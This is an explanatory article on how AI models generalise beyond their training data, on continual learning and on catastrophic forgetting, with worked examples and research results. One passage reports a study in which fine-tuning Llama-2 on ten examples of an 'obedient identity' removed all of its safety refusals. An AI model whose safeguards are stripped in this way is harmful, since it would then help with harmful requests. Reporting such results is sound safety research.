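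Covering a domain in this way can take a lot of data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data of image models. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its frequency was multiplied by a given factor. If a tenfold increase adds 5 points, going from 100 images to 1,000 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Rare concepts therefore need few extra images to improve at first, but there are very many of them.

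### New problems in theoretical physics

By late 2026, the leading models had been trained on such broad data that they could solve unpublished research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such calculations from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of under $3. The graders at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

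With web search switched off, Astra still solved 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers that were not in the prompts, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. Each model attempted the set only once, so the difference between 49 and 46 could be chance. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

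The problems were new, but most closely resembled solved ones. Contributors often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its parameters. For example, a published paper had worked out a quantity in a model of a black hole in five dimensions, and one problem required redoing the derivation in four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, using starting values from a related paper although the prompt gave different ones. In both cases the models followed a familiar pattern over the details of the new task, as when models played an altered game by its usual rules. Astra avoided these errors. The one problem that no model solved reversed the usual calculation, giving a curve and asking for an equation that would produce it.

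These results show reliable generalisation to new examples in a well-covered domain. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar domains. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked into training data.

### ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests unfamiliar domains more directly, since its players have to work out both the rules and the goal of each game. When it appeared in March 2026, leading models almost completely failed. ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* include:

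| Model | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October 2026 | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 2.82% |

All six models had broad pre-training, so that alone does not explain success. Skill at static puzzles does not explain it either, since the DeepSeek model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, in which nothing moves and the examples are given.

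The surrounding software accounts for part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup retains the model's earlier reasoning, the change that had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. There, Astra scored 99.9%, and 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the result to the software, but the same weights produced both scores, and the second setup adds no information about the games. GPT-6's score on the list is 99.95%, close to Astra's in the second setup, so the other scores near 100% may also depend on such software.

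Astra also learned the games from little experience. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median member of the public on 96% of levels. It recorded each game's mechanics in its notes as compact logical rules, which it then used to plan.

The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The format has also been public since March, so a developer could have built thousands of similar games for training. The test games would then be new examples from a domain the model had already been trained on. We can't tell from the scores whether any developer did this.

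### Studies with known training data

Researchers who train their own small models can avoid that uncertainty. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations, shifting each letter along the alphabet and rotating the string, and wrote out their intermediate steps. They were almost perfect on combinations of operations seen in training but nearly always failed on new ones, even when the steps looked plausible. A little fine-tuning on a new combination fixed the failure.

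Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied that we can learn little about large models from such tiny ones. The task also has a single mechanical route to the answer, so it leaves out much of what reasoning models do in practice, such as trying an approach and abandoning it.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 32,767 moves with 15. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to generate the moves, models that had failed to list them did well. The collapse was therefore partly due to the length of the answer, although we would expect a person who knows the method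 to apply it without mistakes.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tests how much pre-training exposure to a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning (RL) can carry a skill over to it. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The researchers generated arithmetic problems with the same structure in different settings, such as a zoo or a school, and controlled how much of each setting the model saw in pre-training. RL carried the skill over to a setting when exposure to it was around 1%, but not when there was almost none. RL also extended the models to longer problems than they had seen, provided the practice problems were just beyond their current ability. If large models behave similarly, pre-training needs to include some material from a domain but need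 not cover it thoroughly.

### Is coverage plus reinforcement learning enough?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in a November 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. One reply is that people inherit much of their learning from evolution. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

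Others think developers can supply the missing practice. They see pre-training as a broad base that reinforcement learning turns into dependable skill wherever developers can build suitable tasks. Ashvin Nair of the coding company Cursor called the generalisation from reinforcement learning "peaky", according to Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, and wanted to bring economically useful tasks into the training distribution. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, is even more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he expects AI to reproduce much of the data that companies once gathered by hand, for example by calling customers, which would make coverage cheaper.

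Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, accepts that this method works but doubts that it will reach most jobs soon. Programs follow exact rules, and software can check a mathematical proof, so training on these tasks closely matches real use. Most office work depends on other people, whose behaviour is much harder to reproduce in training. Lee calls the result a "sim-to-real gap", the robotics term for performance lost between simulation and the real world.

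Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised the same possibility in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). When the host asked what technical obstacle could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, Millidge said models might excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and another OpenAI co-founder, agreed that people still have many advantages, and expected weak judgement and poor self-checking to keep limiting models' usefulness.

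In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the conversation by 张, Schulman argued that training on a task reliably improves performance on it, but that the most important advances came from generalisation nobody had good reason to expect. Predicting the next word produced models that could handle tasks requiring deep understanding, and practice on tasks with checkable answers improved performance on tasks without them. This weakens the case for confidence on either side. Past transfer is a reason to expect more, but developers cannot count on it in a particular domain without a theory of when it occurs.

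The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had objected to the coverage strategy in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them on each piece of software in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. This argument overlooks the possibility that training on enough tasks produces a better general learner. By November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he expected superintelligence by 2030 but still held that gaps in models' ability to learn make them less productive.

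### Three claims that need different evidence

Some of this disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that models need more examples than humans do, that they fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows what that data covers.

Pre-training does require far more examples than human learning. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, who organised the 2023 BabyLM challenge, estimated that children encounter at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on some 15 trillion words and word fragments, over 100,000 times as many. Once trained, however, a model may need few examples to learn something new. Astra needed fewer actions than most people in ARC-AGI-3, and Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models improved substantially over ten plays of the board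 game Earthborne Rangers.

A learner could need trillions of words to acquire general methods and then apply them anywhere, so needing many examples does not imply failing outside them. A learner that picked up each domain from ten examples could still fail in a domain where it had none. Studies with known training data partly support this second possibility. In them, small models often fail on combinations or settings absent from their data, and a little exposure can be enough to prevent this.

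Outsiders usually cannot run that comparison on the leading models. A domain where such a model succeeds may have been in its training data, and a failure may come from missing data or from poor use of the data it had. Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train on tasks of the same kind. The clearest evidence would come from removing a whole domain from the data and retraining, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings. Doing this with a leading language model would require paying for another pre-training run.

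## What continual learning demands in principle

To keep their networks up to date, companies tend to retrain them from scratch at intervals on all the data they have (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024), paying for a full training run each time. Training the existing network only on new data risks catastrophic forgetting, and continuing to train it on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. If a batch of data of the same size arrives every month and each training run makes one pass over its data, a year of monthly retraining processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 batches, compared with 12 for a learner that trains on each batch once.

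### The definition and its neighbours

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the classical definition in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field. Tasks arrive in sequence, each with its own distribution and loss. At step k the learner has the data for task k, but the data for earlier tasks are missing or limited. The aim is to find weights θ that keep this sum low:

L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₖ(θ)

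Here Lᵢ(θ) is the expected loss on task i. A task can be a new skill, a new set of categories or the same problem in a new domain. Old data may be missing because they are too sensitive or too expensive to keep.

Several related problems lack one of these conditions. Transfer learning uses earlier training to do better on a new task, but performance on the old task doesn't count. Domain adaptation, the subject of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, aims for low error in one new domain, usually with the old data still available. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and the learner updates after each, but the distribution may never change, and the learner is usually scored on its next prediction, not on old tasks.

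Periodic full retraining has the same objective as continual learning but has all the old data, so the main problem is cost. Better training methods can reduce it. At an October 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Tinne Tuytelaars described work at KU Leuven, her university, that used all the data from earlier tasks. Careful initialisation, regularisation and choice of batches made training twice as fast, with similar or better performance. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report on the seminar in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*.

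### Three scenarios

How hard continual learning is depends on what the learner knows at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios. The toy problem Split MNIST can illustrate all three. It divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and presents one pair after another.

In task-incremental learning, the learner is always told which task it faces. With the digits, the network is given the pair an image comes from, such as 2 and 3, and only has to choose between those two. Developers could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task. The challenge is to outperform separate networks by using what the tasks have in common.

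In domain-incremental learning, a model solves the same problem in changing settings, such as driving in sunshine and later in snow, and the inputs may not be labelled with the setting they come from. In the digit version, the model classifies each digit as odd or even.

In class-incremental learning, the number of categories grows and the learner has to tell all of them apart. For example, a network that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, has to distinguish a cat from a cow even though no batch of training data contained both. In the digit example, it has to choose among all ten digits.

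In the task-incremental case, the learner is given the input x and the task c and has to compute the label y. In the domain-incremental case, it has to compute y from x alone, and in the class-incremental case, it has to compute both c and y from x. On Split MNIST, random guessing is right half the time when the learner has to say whether a digit is odd or even (domain-incremental), but only a tenth of the time when it has to say which of the ten digits it is (class-incremental). A Split MNIST score therefore means little unless the reader knows which scenario was used.

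Real changes are often gradual and sometimes don't divide into separate tasks. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that pushes boxes with different contents. The right push depends on the box's centre of mass, which can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the robot has to infer it from how the box moves. If the mix of boxes drifts over time, a robot that kept its behaviour fixed on all the old boxes could not improve on the ones that have become common. Mitchell and colleagues consider some forgetting desirable in such cases.

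### Measuring learning and forgetting

The usual measures come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017). Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i, T the number of tasks, and b(j) the accuracy on task j before any training. Then:

average accuracy = mean of R(T, j) over all tasks

backward transfer = mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

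forward transfer = mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T

Suppose a network learns three yes-or-no tasks with these results:

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 95 | 60 | 50 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 90 | 64 |
| After task 3 | 65 | 85 | 93 |

Its average accuracy is (65 + 85 + 93)/3 = 81%. Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, is [(65 − 95) + (85 − 90)]/2 = −17.5 points. Forward transfer, the average head start on a task the network has not yet trained on, is [(60 − 50) + (64 − 50)]/2 = 12 points.

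Average accuracy can mislead on its own. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second with one that scores 100% and 0%. Both average 50%, but one forgot everything and the other learned nothing new. Backward transfer can mislead too, since a model that learns nothing new has nothing to lose and scores a respectable zero. It helps to add learning accuracy, the mean of R(j, j), which shows how well the model did on each task just after training on it. The three are related:

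average accuracy = learning accuracy + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

In the table, learning accuracy is 92.7%, and 92.7 − ⅔ × 17.5 = 81.

This relation helps explain a result from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who trained an ordinary network on 20 tasks, each using digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points. Learning accuracy must have risen from about 61% to 81%, so the network learned each task better but forgot far more of it afterwards. The same design reached 89% when the data from all tasks were shuffled together, so it had enough capacity for all 20.

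Researchers define forward transfer differently. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares R(j, j) with the accuracy of a separate network trained only on task j. If such networks reached 92% on task 2 and 91% on task 3, forward transfer in the example would be [(90 − 92) + (93 − 91)]/2 = 0. Earlier training gave the network a head start on these tasks but did not raise its average accuracy after it had trained on them.

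Nobody can fill in such a table completely for a large language model, because the model has far more abilities than any set of tests covers. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar noted that testing can require more resources than fine-tuning. They suggested smaller test sets, and methods for inferring forgetting from changes in the model's weights or internal activity.

### Stability and plasticity

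Stability is the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. Measures that improve one often weaken the other, a problem known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. For example, if a network has a single weight w, the old task might need w = 3 and the new one w = 5. Adding a penalty k × (w − 3)² to the new loss (w − 5)² puts the best w at (5 + 3k)/(1 + k), which is 5 when k = 0, 4 when k = 1, and approaches 3 as k grows. Changing k therefore improves one task at the expense of the other. A second weight could remove the conflict if the network can tell which task it faces.

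Large pre-trained models have many more weights and start with broad knowledge. Christopher Kanan and colleagues report that size, pre-training and design fundamentally alter the trade-off, but it is still unclear when size alone is enough to limit forgetting. Kanan argued at the seminar that the goal should be to maximise retained competence and forward transfer per unit of computation, rather than to minimise forgetting, because computation is more expensive than storage.

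Another speaker, Martin Mundt, questioned whether adding knowledge without forgetting is the right ideal. In a collection of books spanning 250 years, language and society change so much that some knowledge becomes obsolete. The sum of losses in the classical definition does not account for this. If an old task's data name one governor of Pennsylvania and a new task's data name another, no single answer to "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" fits both, and users want only the new answer.

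### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what it would take to guarantee that a learner never forgets. They assume each task has a criterion for success, such as an error below some limit on every example. A learner is optimal if, after each task, its weights meet the criteria for all the tasks so far, whichever tasks arrive. This definition assumes that such weights exist.

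Suppose a model has one weight, w, and any value from 2 to 4 passes task 1. The learner chooses 2.5 and keeps no other record. Task 2 then requires a value from 3 to 6. Values from 3 to 4 would pass both tasks, but the learner cannot know this, because the range for task 1 might have been only 2 to 2.8. It can be sure of success only if it has kept the whole range. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory, meaning that the learner can reconstruct every solution that earlier tasks have not ruled out, counting solutions that always perform alike as one. This does not necessarily require storing every example, since two numbers are enough to describe the range for one weight. With many weights, however, the set of passing solutions can have a more complicated shape after each task, so its description keeps growing.

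Their other theorem states that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in practical time. Both theorems assume that the tasks can produce a very wide variety of passing sets. In the hardness theorem, for example, the possible sets could include every polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. In effect, the learner can assume almost nothing about how one task relates to the next.

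Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate this computational hardness with a linear model, but the example is doubtful. The model succeeds if its weights satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and a learner that stored the whole list could find such weights quickly by linear programming. For neural networks, the worst case is hard even with a single task, since fitting a tiny network perfectly to one dataset can be NP-hard. Gradient descent works in practice because typical cases are easier and an imperfect fit is good enough.

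Approximate continual learners can benefit in the same way, especially since real tasks resemble one another far more than the theorems require. They can also minimise total loss instead of guaranteeing performance on every task, and doing so sometimes needs very little memory. For the one-weight network with squared error, the best w over all examples so far is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², so two running totals can replace all the old data. Deep networks have no known exact summary of this kind, but a small sample of old examples can approximate one. Knoblauch and colleagues say their result explains why methods that store or imitate old data had proved more reliable than those that only restrict changes to the weights. They also note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximations with guarantees, though nobody had yet tried to derive one for continual learning.

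### The big world argument

The definition leaves open whether a learner could ever finish learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that it couldn't. They set out this "big world hypothesis" in a 2024 paper and again in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview about their company, Oak Lab.

They start from the premise that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea by modelling the agent as a program running inside a larger computation. However large the agent becomes, its environment has more capacity.

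But an agent doesn't need to represent the whole world, and the part that matters to it may be compressible. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world view with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models converge on a single model of reality as they grow. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) makes the disagreement more precise by modelling a decision-maker with limited memory, whose loss can fall to zero only if its cognitive resources grow faster than the world's complexity. Whether AI's resources grow that fast is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between domains. More computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which adds to the complexity they have to deal with.

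Any fixed approximation goes stale, because a limited agent does best with one tuned to the part of the world it is in, and it will later find itself in another part. Suppose a model can store only one number and has to predict the daily temperature in a place with 180 days at 0° followed by 180 days at 20°. The best fixed number is 10, which gives a squared error of 100 every day. A model that copies yesterday's temperature is wrong only when the season changes, and its average squared error is about 2.2. The yearly pattern never changes, so updating helps only because the model is so small. A slightly larger model that used the date would make no errors and never need an update. Whether a fixed model goes stale therefore depends on what it leaves out. The model that copies yesterday's temperature also forgets the summer temperature every winter, so the argument supports continued learning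 more strongly than it supports keeping old abilities.

Sutton and Javed conclude that learning must not stop. Their interviewer objected that recent self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators against the real world, and that the agent should do this itself. On this account, learning did continue, but partly in the engineers and their software. A company that retrains its model every month, or a system that keeps notes, may also count as continuing to learn. Sutton objects that the weights of today's language models never change in use, but his premises do not show that the weights themselves must change. Lewandowski and colleagues derive a setting in which any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But their objective rewards continual adaptation, and their experiments measure that adaptation against a copy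 of the agent that has stopped learning. Much of the conclusion therefore follows from how they set up the problem.

### When, where and how learning happens

Hou and colleagues find three assumptions behind classical research and turn each into a question. The first is that learning takes place in a training stage before release. They ask when learning happens, which could be in pre-training, in later training or during use. The second is that the weights hold what the model has learned. They ask where the result goes, which could be into the weights or into notes, reusable programs and rules outside them. The third is that gradient descent on supplied data makes the changes. They ask how the change comes about, which could be from fixed data, from the model's own attempts or without gradients.

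The answers can change over time. One system in the survey first collects skills in an external library and later trains them into the weights. External records are easy to write and inspect, but recall from them is less stable. Hou and colleagues don't count extra reasoning on a single question as continual learning unless it leaves something the system can use on later questions. They also exclude rule files that people edit by hand, because the system isn't learning from its own experience.

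Whatever the answers, a continual learning method has to meet five requirements:

- It learns quickly, reaching good accuracy on a new task from few examples. For systems that learn in use, the relevant figure is the gain over the same system without its accumulated experience.
- It retains old abilities that are still useful. Backward transfer should be close to zero or positive, with high learning accuracy, and knowledge that is out of date should not count as a loss.
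- Related tasks help one another, in both directions if possible. Learning the violin should be easier after the piano, and might even improve the piano playing.
- Memory and computation stay within fixed limits as tasks accumulate. This includes the cost of running the system, since some methods save on training but make every later answer more expensive.
- It recognises when to update. Few real data streams announce a new task, and a faulty sensor can look much like a changed world.

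## Catastrophic forgetting and how it arises

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a small network that learned to add. They trained it on 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 1 until it got all of them right, and then only on 17 sums with a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20%, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the 15th round the network got none of them right.

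People forget too, but more gradually than neural networks. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded fairly slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost the old pairs abruptly, and in 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in several other networks. These researchers blamed the network's use of a single set of weights to store everything it learns. The sums 9 + 1 and 9 + 2 share an input and use many of the same weights, so a change that corrects one answer also alters the other.

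### How a step on one task changes another

Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes one step of gradient descent on task B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses and η the learning rate. The step changes the weights by −η × g_B, so

change in loss on A ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B) + ½η² × (g_B · H g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction and the step on B also lowers A's loss, whereas if it is negative, the step raises it. H is the table of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

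Once the network has fitted A, its loss on A is close to a minimum and g_A is close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes and the curvature term dominates. At a minimum the loss is flat or curves upwards in every direction, so the curvature term is never negative. The first step on B can therefore hardly help A and will usually harm it slightly. That step also moves the weights away from A's minimum, so g_A is no longer zero. If later steps on B go in roughly the same direction, g_A · g_B becomes negative and the first term adds to the damage. A smaller learning rate reduces the harm per step, but the network then needs more steps to learn B.

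### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has weights w₁ and w₂, output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and squared error as its loss. Task A has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and task B has one example, with input (0.6, 0.8) and target 0. Starting from zero, training on A gives the weights (1, 0), which solve A but produce 0.6 on B. Training on B alone then subtracts multiples of (0.6, 0.8) until the output on B is 0. This takes the weights to (0.64, −0.48), and the output on A falls from 1 to 0.64.

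With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step on B raises the loss on A from 0 to 0.0013, entirely because of the curvature term. The second step adds 0.0034. The first term contributes 0.0023 of that because the gradients now oppose each other. By the end of training on B, the loss on A is 0.13.

This was avoidable, because the weights (1, −0.75) solve both tasks. But many pairs of weights fit B's data equally well, and gradient descent stops at the nearest one. If the network trained on A again and then on B again, its error on A would shrink from 0.36 to 0.13, and every further round would multiply it by 0.36. Alternating between the tasks therefore leads to the joint solution. This is the basic idea behind replay, which mixes old examples into new training.

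*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from experiments, mostly on small models of up to 46 million parameters (weights). The models could learn new data without forgetting the old, but only if they had enough capacity for both.

How much the two-weight network forgets depends on the overlap between the two inputs, whose dot product is 0.6. Each change of 1 in the output on B changes the output on A by 0.6. If B's input were (0, 1), the inputs would not overlap, and training on B would not change the output on A. But the same overlap lets a network generalise. If B's target were 1 and the network's weights started at zero, training on B alone would bring the output on A to 0.6, most of the way to the right answer. Most early remedies tried to reduce overlap inside the network, and French notes that some of them made the network worse at generalising to new examples.

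### Lost knowledge or lost access

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of the knowledge needed for the right one. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured forgetting by how long a network took to relearn its old data, a method the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had used to study human memory. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where they could not.

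Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard safety test. After they trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then raised the refusal rate to about 99%. The first ten examples seem unlikely to have erased the original safety training, but refusing is simple enough that the second ten might have taught it afresh.

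Their experiment with invented biographies avoids this problem. A model learned facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then learned to answer questions about them. When the researchers trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They briefly retrained copies of the model on half the old questions and tested them on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday does not help with another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have failed the test. Copies taken after 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of the new training scored 96%.

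Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept its knowledge but lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. Early in the new training, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, as in the second step of the two-weight example.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts came back without retraining on old data. They also used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question into two halves. For example, the hometowns of group A came from one half of a list of cities, and those of group B from the other. After a model had learned both groups, the researchers fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the model had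 learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

The explanation again involves overlap, because questions about hometowns all have similar wording. A training step on one new person therefore also changes the model's internal state for every old person, in proportion to the dot product of the two people's inputs. At first, the new examples all push the model towards B's half of the answers. Suppose that for an old person from group A, the model scores Boston, the right answer, at 5, Chicago at 3, and Lyon, which is in B's half, at 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city in B's half, Lyon rises to 6 and the model answers Lyon. But it still ranks Boston above Chicago, and subtracting the 4 would restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted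 the shared shift from their model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal state to a fixed size. Because that size is fixed, a large shared shift reduces the part of the state that distinguishes one person from another. The new people also become harder to tell apart, so once the model has learned their individual facts, further training shrinks the shift. In a simplified version of the model without normalisation, recall of A never recovered.

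The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had already learned. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When the new facts were the makers of real products, recall did not recover. The kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful for the new task and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, so the explanation for why recall did not recover is less certain than the finding that the old facts were still in the model.

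The slow decline is a real loss, because small changes specific to each fact build up instead of cancelling out. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fast suppression of behaviour and slow drift in a model's representations. A model can retain traces even of facts it no longer uses correctly. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), such facts kept a median of 69% of their log-probability gain from training.

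### Tokens missing from the new data

The biography experiments used English throughout. When the new data is in another language or notation, much of the forgetting has a different source, according to Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words and word fragments. For each token it stores a row of weights called an output embedding, and it scores the token as a possible next word by taking the dot product of that row with its internal state h. At each position in the training text, the gradient for a token's row is

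(p − 1) × h if the token comes next, and p × h if it does not

where p is the probability the model gave the token. Training on Korean text therefore lowers the scores of absent English tokens at every position and never raises them.

These gradients are tiny because p is tiny, but the usual training algorithm, Adam, makes up for that. It divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent size:

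step = η × average gradient / (recent size + ε)

Here ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ produces a step of 0.91η, almost as large as the step from a steady gradient a thousand times bigger. The rows of absent tokens therefore drift about as fast as weights that are learning something.

Han and colleagues tested this by training six models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text while freezing different groups of weights. In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31–51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the main body of the network prevented only 0.4–12.3%. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at the learning rate that suited it best, but showed the same pattern at a lower rate.

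Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone has a similar effect to freezing. In the example above, it cuts the step from 0.91η to about 0.001η. This change prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, usually without reducing how much the models learned. Results varied widely for one of them, Pythia-410M. In two of its six runs, the change prevented little forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

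Han and colleagues also counted how often the correct next token in a sample of old text was rare in the new data. For two models from the Pythia family, they compared this share with the increase in loss on the old text:

| New data | Tokens in old text that are rare in new data | Increase in loss, Pythia-410M | Increase in loss, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
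| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 |

An increase of 0.657 lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token by almost half, while an increase of 0.043 lowers it by about 4%. The share of rare tokens puts the three kinds of data in the right order but poorly predicts the amount of forgetting, which is about eight times higher for Korean than for code in the smaller model.

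Models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters forgot much less, with increases of about 0.1 after 40 million tokens of Korean. This may be partly because they saw little new text for their size. In longer runs, their forgetting was still increasing at 160 million tokens.

When the new data consisted of English instructions, with few unfamiliar tokens, freezing the output embeddings of the Pythia models prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers in the body of the network prevented 28–40% but slightly reduced learning. The best part of the network to freeze therefore depends on the data. Zheng and colleagues raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44% by freezing the lowest layers, but when Han and colleagues tried this with Korean, the model forgot more and learned less.

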